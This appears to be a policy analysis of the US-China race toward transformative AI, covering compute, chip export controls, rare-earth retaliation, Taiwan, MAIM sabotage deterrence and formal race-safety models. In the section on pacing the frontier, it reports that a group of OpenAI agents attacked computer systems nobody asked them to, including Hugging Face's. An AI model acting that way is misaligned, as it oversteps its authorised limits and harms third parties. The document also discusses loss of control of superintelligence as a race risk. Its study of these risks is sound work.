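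The available data fit very different values of σ. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ with two models. In the basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, σ is close to zero. Choosing between them requires knowing whether researchers can predict from small experiments what will work at full size. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Developers can already make some predictions from very small models, but these predictions may be less reliable for the largest models.

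METR's findings don't settle the question either. Progress at Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in training compute, so more research labour evidently helped. But it may stop helping once experiments become the scarcer input. Anthropic employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up the company's overall progress by about 1.7 times. Such a large difference would suggest that something besides labour already limits research, but METR considers the employees' answers very weak evidence.

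Even with plenty of compute for experiments, research could slow down as the easier ideas run out. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity called *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1 once AI research is fully automated, better AI researchers improve their successors fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Estimates from three areas of AI research, based on limited historical data, centre on 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

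If AI progress near the end of a race is limited by how many experiments researchers can run, the United States could use its additional chips to try more ideas, but its lead would grow slowly. China would have trouble overtaking it even with equally good AI researchers.

Even if experiments aren't the limit, AI systems doing research still need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matched top human researchers, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least a million of them, and probably several million, if each needed as much computing power as today's models. A rival with a sixteenth of the chips could run more than 60,000, far more than the thousands of people leading companies employ. A chip shortage would then delay China's own acceleration but not prevent it, and the outcome would depend heavily on who started first.

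A lag measured in months would also be harder to interpret. At the growth rate used earlier, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a lead of about 13 months. If progress were ten times faster in both countries, the same advantage would give a lead of under six weeks, but American models would improve as much in those weeks as they now do in 13 months.

### Electricity, money, data and talent

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, points out that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that power can't replace missing chips. But the United States could run short of power for its chips. Former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson warns that electricity shortages could seriously constrain American AI, according to Caithness Business' *What China Understands About AI and Energy That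 the US Doesn’t* (2026). If American companies couldn't power all their chips, they would lose part of their advantage. A US power shortage would help China most in the 2030s, when China may have enough chips to use its extra power.

The United States has the financial advantage for now. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, though Heffernan notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small developers are unprofitable and need a steady supply of new models to attract funding, Hindustan Times reports, so a chip shortage can quickly leave them short of money. But American developers also depend on investors' patience, and if those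 investors lost confidence, Beijing could keep spending for reasons other than profit.

Data gives neither country a clear advantage. Qian says developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A data shortage would hinder AI research less than most fields, because a program can quickly test whether a change to a model helped, while a test in biology may require a slow laboratory experiment. If transformative AI had to learn mainly from factories and laboratories, China's lead in installing industrial robots could become an advantage.

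More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more are staying. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. A Shanghai investor told the Hindustan Times that talent might follow computing power out of China.

AI Futures Project concludes that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much talent as the United States. In its model, even 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best people now working, make progress only 25 times faster. That comparison makes talent look less important than it is. If the same relation held for small increases, four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times faster. If doubling both researchers and compute also doubles the rate of progress, a fivefold US lead in compute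 would speed up progress by a factor of 2.4, so the United States would still be ahead, but by less than AI Futures Project suggests.

### A cheap discovery or a stolen model

A new method that needed very little compute could make the chip lead much less valuable. China wouldn't necessarily benefit, because American researchers might find it first, and AI Futures Project argues that such discoveries soon leak, partly because companies hire each other's researchers. A Chinese method, like DeepSeek's efficiency gains, would help China only while it stayed secret, unless it worked so well that extra chips hardly improved the results.

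Theft is the more immediate danger. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced states can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't stop them. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher were built in the near future, China could probably steal its training recipe and perhaps its weights.

Unlike earlier models, a model that can do AI research could do much of the work of building its own successor, so a state that stole one would not necessarily fall behind again. The theft would end the American head start, and the race would then depend on how many copies of the model each side had enough chips to run.

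### An American slowdown

American companies could also give up some of the lead on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the idea, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins".

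Amodei accepts that the size of the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down alone. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, a lead of 6.5 months would disappear in 13 months. It would probably last longer than that, because Chinese developers couldn't distill improvements that American companies hadn't made, but they could still overtake the American developers if the slowdown lasted long enough.

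### Spreading AI instead of arriving first

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argues that countries gain lasting power from a technology more by using it widely than by inventing it. His argument applies to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost any business can use. In work quoted by ChinaTalk, Ding says that a rising power with strong innovation but weak diffusion (the spread of technology through its economy) is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest. On this view, a country could reach transformative AI months after a rival and still benefit more from it.

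In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ding said that China ranked much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of diffusion, such as the use of cloud computing. This is evidence against the view, which people often use his argument to suggest, that China could win without the best models. However, those measures cover older technologies, and China may do better with AI.

Beijing's AI+ initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy and the state. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes China's strategy as putting long-term development ahead of superintelligence. A speaker on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says China is running several races at once, for better models, cheaper models and wider use. Free open-weight models help widen use. Heffernan reports that Chinese models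 often lead in text processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models.

Anthropic accepts that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. But wide use also requires chips, and American companies have more users so far. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours.

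Ding's view is most persuasive if AI improves steadily and the follower soon has nearly the same abilities. Companies would then need years to reorganise their work around AI, and a few months' delay in getting the best model would matter little. Ding's view is less persuasive if AI can take over AI research, because the leader could pull far ahead before most businesses had adopted even the earlier models.

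### Which country each case favours

The United States is more likely to reach transformative AI first in most cases before 2030. Except where noted, the table assumes that it keeps its present chip advantage until then.

| Timing | What decides the outcome | Country favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Compute for experiments limits automated research | United States, with a lead that grows slowly |
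| Before 2030 | AI researchers need few large experiments | United States if it automates research first; its lead could grow quickly |
| Before 2030 | China steals an AI researcher's weights | United States, but only narrowly, because it can run more copies |
| Before 2030 | A discovery makes large amounts of compute unnecessary | Whichever country finds it and keeps it secret |
| Before 2030 | The United States slows for longer than its lead allows and China doesn't | China |
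| Before 2030 | American investors stop paying for new data centres | China gains, but still lacks chips |
| 2030s | Equipment controls keep Chinese chip production small | United States |
| 2030s | China mass-produces advanced chips and electricity is the main limit | China |
| Any date | Wide use matters more than the best model | Neither clearly; China is pushing adoption, but the United States has more chips and users |

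## Retaliation, Taiwan and the risk of sabotage

A country that can't catch up with the leader in AI may still be able to slow the leader down. China could withhold minerals that American industry needs, stop chips from leaving Taiwan or sabotage American data centres. So far it has relied on withholding minerals, usually in response to American controls, and at least once this has helped it win a change in American policy.

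### How a hub becomes a weapon

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how trade that makes countries depend on one another can give one of them power over the rest. Networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions.

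American chip controls have both effects. Washington can stop TSMC from serving Huawei, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips helps it see who uses cloud computing.

When a country uses a hub as a weapon, it warns everyone else who depends on that hub. They can build substitutes, as China is doing with its foundries and design software, or acquire hubs of their own. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping said China must make international production chains more dependent on it, as a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against foreigners who might cut off its supplies. The speech appears in *Chained to China*, a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The commission adds that China's export licences also have a panopticon effect, because Beijing can ask foreign buyers who will use a mineral and so learn where their supply chains are weakest.

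### Gallium, rare earths and the truce

China's first controls covered gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radio chips. China produced 99% of the world's supply in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. More controls followed, and the commission links most of them to a particular American measure.

| Announced | Chinese control | American measure, in the commission's reading |
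|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Chip controls of October 2022 |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Chip controls of October 2023 |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | Probably talks with allies about chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Chip controls of December 2024 |
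| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them | Tariffs |

The rare earth controls did the most damage because they threatened American production of cars, weapons and medical devices. China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Only a little over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, but even a small share can matter a great deal if a factory can't run without it.

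In October 2025 Beijing added five more rare earths to its export controls and, as the United States had done, extended its controls to goods made abroad. The new rules covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A $50,000 machine would have needed Beijing's approval if it contained $50 worth of them. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

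Neither side carried out its threat. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year. In return, the United States postponed its rule extending trade restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). Washington was now willing to trade technology controls for minerals. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit bargain that followed, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals.

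The American rule of 16 November 2026 on rented chips put that bargain in doubt. The next day China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January 2027, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. It had already extended the suspension of the October rules to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January.

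China still controls exports of the minerals while these suspensions last. Exporters need licences, and the ban on sales to the American military remains in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American officials have complained that rare earth magnets arrive too slowly.

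Beijing seems to be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, as saying that China is being patient but has "many options". Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Meanwhile, China has retaliated in narrower fields. It tightened controls on drone parts in August, after American restrictions on drones and robots, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). On 30 November it announced export licence requirements for advanced humanoid robots, a market in which Chinese companies made 97% of shipments in the first three quarters of the year, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over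 security concerns*.

Japan's experience suggests that the United States will depend on China's rare earths for longer than Trump predicted in November, when he said it would have all it needed in ten months. Japan bought more than 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010, when Beijing informally cut off supplies during a dispute over islands. Japan then paid for mines elsewhere, built stockpiles and looked for substitutes, but 15 years later it still depended on China for 60%. If the United States moves at a similar pace, China will keep its leverage through the years in which many forecasters expect transformative AI.

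The threat of retaliation therefore limits how hard Washington can press its chip lead. China imported roughly 90 immersion DUV scanners a year in 2024 and 2025, and a bill called the MATCH Act would restrict further sales and servicing. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argues for such a ban, and the discussion suggests that a gradual restriction may be less likely to set off another rare earths crisis. A gradual restriction gives Beijing no single event to respond to, but it also gives Chinese factories time to stockpile machines. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, predicts that Washington will settle somewhere between trading its controls away and enforcing them strictly.

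### Nexperia and the cheap chips in cars

Simple chips can be a choke point too. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, saying it wanted to stop operations from moving to China. China responded by banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers soon ran short, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Both governments later backed down, but a Dutch court had already taken control of the company away from Wingtech.

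The company has since split in practice. Its Chinese units stopped following orders from the Dutch head office in October 2025 and have been approving Chinese wafer suppliers. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze the Dutch parent company's stakes in these units and the stakes held by its equipment arm until 2029. The stakes are worth about $318 million in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. On 11 November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech replied that the order has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages. Its court-appointed managers proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese business and a minority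 stake in the rest, but Wingtech refused, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

The Dutch authorities could decide who ran Nexperia, but they couldn't make its factory in Dongguan ship chips. American chip designers are vulnerable in the same way because they rely on factories in Taiwan.

### The silicon shield

Taiwan's leaders have long hoped that the island's chip industry protects it, an idea that commentators have called the "silicon shield" since about 2000. Chinese manufacturers need Taiwanese chips, so an attack would badly damage China's economy. The United States needs them too, which gives it a reason to defend Taiwan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January that a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's factories would be "an economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end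 the AI investment boom*.

American export controls may be weakening a deterrent to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. *US export controls on AI and semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that if China learns to manage without Taiwan's best chips while the United States still depends on them, Chinese leaders may conclude that a war would hurt America more than China.

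Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that the AI race could give China a reason to attack Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they could see taking or blockading Taiwan as a way to both slow American AI and advance unification. They would also have a reason to hurry, because an attack would achieve less once TSMC could make and package enough chips in Arizona. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* suggests that Beijing might accept a global depression if it gained a lasting advantage in AI.

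This is a preventive motive, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In simplified form, an attack makes sense to its leaders if

chance that the rival's lead proves decisive × share of that danger the attack removes > cost of the attack ÷ cost of losing the race.

If leaders think losing the race would be five times as bad as a war over Taiwan, the right-hand side is 20%. If they also think an attack would halve the chance that the American lead proves decisive, their estimate of that chance determines whether attacking is worthwhile. At 30%, an attack would reduce it by only 15 percentage points, which is too little, but at 60% the reduction would be 30 points, which is enough. A change in what Beijing believes about AI could therefore matter as much as a change in the military balance.

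Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan. They also point to China's weak economy, corruption and inexperience in its armed forces, and the possibility that Beijing sees talk of human-level AI as hype. According to The Straits Times, US intelligence agencies say that Chinese leaders don't currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. However, Chinese companies now have more reason to expect to fall behind. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president said the November restrictions would slow the training of the company's models.

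### What a war would cost each side

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. China's economy would shrink by 11% and America's by 6.6%. South Korea's and Japan's would shrink more, by 23% and 14.7%. Bloomberg Economics assumes a 40% loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

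The model combines chip shortages, lost trade and falling markets. It assumes that factories that need chips cut their output in proportion to the shortage, because a car missing even one cheap chip is unfinished. It also includes a blockade, with milder assumptions.

| Assumption | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 75% outside China | 60% |
| Fall in output of other goods that need chips | 65% outside China | 30% |
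| Trade between the United States and China | None | 50% tariffs |
| Tariffs between US allies and China | 50% | 25% |
| Rise in a measure of financial uncertainty | 5 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |

In a war, China would keep its own chips at home, which would limit its manufacturers' shortage to 30%. The estimate could easily be too low, because it leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and assumes that neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Economics also warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the American loss larger. According to Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that American output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming.

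Epoch AI also estimates, in an October 2026 study, that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The study uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace how the effects of a Taiwan crisis or a break in trade would spread from chips to the products that contain them. A shortage of phone chips, for example, also reduces orders for screens and batteries. Such models usually assume that industries can't change their mix of inputs, which is reasonable for the first months of a crisis but exaggerates the damage later, when companies have found substitutes.

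The losses in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario give a ratio of only 1.7, but they also include sanctions and financial panic, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both still point in the same direction, which counts against the claim that export controls have left China with little to lose. For example, TSMC still makes most of the chips that Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. China would also lose much of its trade with rich countries, even if it became self-sufficient in chips.

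Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) reached a gloomier conclusion for the United States in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*. They ran an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which US officials, congressional staff and people from industries that use chips responded to Chinese attempts to take over Taiwan, some peaceful and some contested. The American side never gained an advantage and had no good short-term options. Supporting Taiwanese resistance risked economic turmoil that voters might not tolerate for long.

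An exercise of this kind shows which choices people found difficult, but it doesn't measure how much output a country would lose. Its result is compatible with the economic estimates, since a democracy might give way over a smaller loss than an authoritarian government would accept. A war model also can't cover the peaceful takeover, in which China could gain influence over the factories without the destruction and sanctions that make a war so expensive.

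The balance for AI alone is different from the balance for the whole economy. The United States would lose nearly all of its new AI chips, while China could go on making Huawei's until it ran out of foreign memory and spare parts. But American companies would keep the chips they already had. Suppose the United States has 29 million H100e and China has 4 million, not counting rented chips, and American production stops completely. If China made 1 million in the first year and doubled its output every year, which is much faster than Epoch AI expects, it would not catch up until the fifth year.

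Cutting off Taiwan would therefore do more to stop the gap from growing than to close it. This would help China little if American companies could already reach transformative AI with the chips they have, and much more if they needed ten times as many. Capturing the factories would be more valuable to China than closing them, but Bloomberg Economics notes that fighting could damage them and that their engineers might not want to work. The factories would also need Dutch and American parts.

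Moving chip production to Arizona is the obvious American precaution, and RAND recommended reducing the concentration of production in Taiwan. In the long run, this would leave China with less to gain from an attack. Until then, it gives China the reason to hurry that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, and it may make Taiwan doubt that Washington will defend it later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends using American dependence on Taiwan to persuade businesses and Beijing that the island's stability is worth protecting.

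### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could hack and damage a rival's AI project for far less than the cost of a war, and then deny responsibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicts that states will use the threat of such attacks to stop one another from seizing dominance. Rivals would have good reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, because that state could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

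Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. A threatened state would first spy on its rivals, then secretly sabotage their training runs, for example by corrupting data or tampering with chips. If that failed, it could openly hack data centres and the power plants that supply them or, as a last resort, bomb them. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and develop ways to check that ordinary AI projects are harmless.

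The nuclear comparison is imperfect because MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss.

It may not be able to see that in time. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are running a chatbot or training a superhuman AI researcher. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the pace of progress. Spies could find out more, but if American companies protected their models better, rivals would know less and might assume the worst and act on it.

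It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so there may be no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. If the red line is full automation of research, the leader might cross it and pull away within weeks. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check and would apply earlier, but it would forbid a lot of ordinary development, and better algorithms would soon make it outdated. States could agree on a line in advance, though the leader would have to accept a limit on its lead.

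Even if a state has good information and sets a clear line, its rival might not believe the threat. A threat of secret hacking is believable because hacking carries little risk for the attacker, but it may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Bombing a data centre could do more lasting damage, but the victim might be a nuclear power with strong reason to retaliate. Supporters of MAIM can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since even a small chance of losing a very expensive site might make a company's investors and its government hesitate.

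The chip lead affects how well such threats would work, because China would probably run out of computing power first in an exchange of attacks on data centres. If each side lost the equivalent of a million H100 chips, the United States would lose about 3% of its total and China about a quarter. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has about 4% of the computing power in the United States, so destroying it could ruin one training run but would leave American developers with most of their chips. China's chips would also be an easier target if Beijing gathered them into a single national project.

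A long shutdown at TSMC would slow American AI more than the loss of any single data centre, because so much of the chip supply chain depends on a few places. Bloomberg Economics expects that in a war China would use cyberattacks or cut undersea cables to disrupt the utilities that Taiwan's factories need.

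## How the size of the lead affects the conduct of a race

A developer that is far ahead can spend more time making its systems safe and still finish first. This is the main reason to think that a large American lead would make the race safer as well as easier to win. Formal models of races support this, but only if the nearest rival is far behind, the leader uses the extra time for safety, and neither side misjudges the other.

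### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is

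leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the other team's is 0.1 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose full safety, its score would be −0.1, and the other team could win with any safety level below 0.2. The other team would take that risk, because at an enmity of 1 it considers losing to the leader as bad as a disaster. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.8, which the other team could match only by taking no precautions, and this creates a 20% chance of disaster.

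If the second team's capability is 0.8 instead, the gap is only 0.1. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

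In this model, full safety reduces a team's capability by one unit. Applying the model to a real lead means comparing that lead with the delay full safety would require. If the delay were a year, a lead of 6.5 months would give a safety level of 0.54 at an enmity of 1, and a lead of 12 months would be enough for full safety. If the delay were three years, even a 12-month lead would leave a 67% chance of disaster. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and these results also depend on the harsh assumption that the team behind would rather risk disaster than lose.

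### The nearest rival may be another American company

In this model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced AI. Tighter chip controls could put Chinese developers years behind both companies without giving either one more time, because the two would still be close to each other.

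Extra competitors raise the risk of disaster. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when more teams compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

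A national lead therefore gives American companies time for safety only if they slow down together. After DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that a single law could bind all the Western companies, but that nobody has authority over both the United States and China. In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of agreement between American companies might be illegal without the government's support.

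### Rivals close behind and hidden progress

In the example above, the trailing team never wins, so only the leader's precautions matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not cut corners on safety unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind does cut corners, and the danger to everyone would fall if it caught up.

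A narrow lead can be more dangerous than no lead, even if a wide lead is safer than both. Chinese developers have strong engineers and models about half a year behind, so the US lead over them could be narrow enough to be dangerous in this way, although no one has measured how narrow that is. If it is, mild chip controls could be worse than either very strict controls or none.

What each side knows about the other also affects the danger, but the models disagree about how. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% in that case and 67% when all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, teams that find they are nearly level cut their precautions drastically.

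In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. On balance, publishing every state's capabilities is safer than having each state know only its own, except when a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory. They also cite earlier work showing that a state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up. An American government that overestimates China's progress could therefore take risks that its actual lead makes unnecessary.

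These models treat the choice of safety as a single decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two companies change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research. A disaster would end both companies' profits, so the leader has a selfish reason to slow down. In one stable outcome, the leader races a certain distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

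Starting from the safe level, mutual restraint is worth more to the companies than a permanent race if

yearly disaster risk from racing > (1 − *g*) × yearly profit growth from racing,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible speed of AI development. If racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the risk has to exceed about 5% a year. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Only at high levels is racing no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about their own profits, so concern for everyone else would make restraint easier.

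Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race was safest when teams lacked information, but those teams could not respond to one another. American and Chinese developers have competed for years and keep adjusting to each other, so the newer model is probably the better guide. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to companies.

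### Spending the lead on caution

Amodei's proposal to slow down is the most prominent attempt to use a lead. He made it because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

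The plan has three steps. First, companies admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Developers in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can check compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for American legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over AI research.

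The second step depends on the lead over China, because Chinese developers wouldn't be part of it. In the interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending perhaps six months of it on safety. The same share of a 6.5-month lead would be about seven weeks. A full extra year would use up nearly twice the present lead if Chinese developers kept going. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a much larger lead, like the one in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, or Chinese participation.

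A country can enlarge its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Amodei prefers export controls because speeding up uses up the time needed for caution. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the September essay also backed limits on chipmaking equipment, protection against theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation. The speed limit on automated research has a further advantage, because faster progress would shorten the lead, measured in months, while people would still need about as long to study a model and decide whether to release it.

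Zilan Qian, a GovAI researcher, doubts that American leaders would ever consider the US lead large enough to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large it had to be, none had a clear answer. People still describe China as catching up, regardless of test results, because they also worry about its electricity, its engineers and its use of AI in industry. Qian argues that they often mistake plans for achievements and a few successful people for a general trend. DeepSeek, for example, had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If each new worry raises the required lead, American leaders can always argue that the country must get further ahead before slowing down.

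President Trump's remarks in September 2026 support Qian. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", about twice the lead most tests show, and still said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

A larger lead could still be useful despite one president's refusal, because another government might use it. Amodei's argument requires only that a lead makes slowing possible. Congress could also answer Qian by deciding how large a lead is enough before the next alarming Chinese model appears. For instance, a law could limit the pace of development whenever Chinese models are more than nine months behind on a given test. Politicians would have to agree on both the threshold and the test.

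### Whether racing is in a country's own interest

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to cooperate, because racing becomes more dangerous as the prize appears more valuable. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong motive to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power could also be too powerful for its makers to control.

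*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and encourages secrecy that prevents a proper public debate. Officials who fear coming second might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI.

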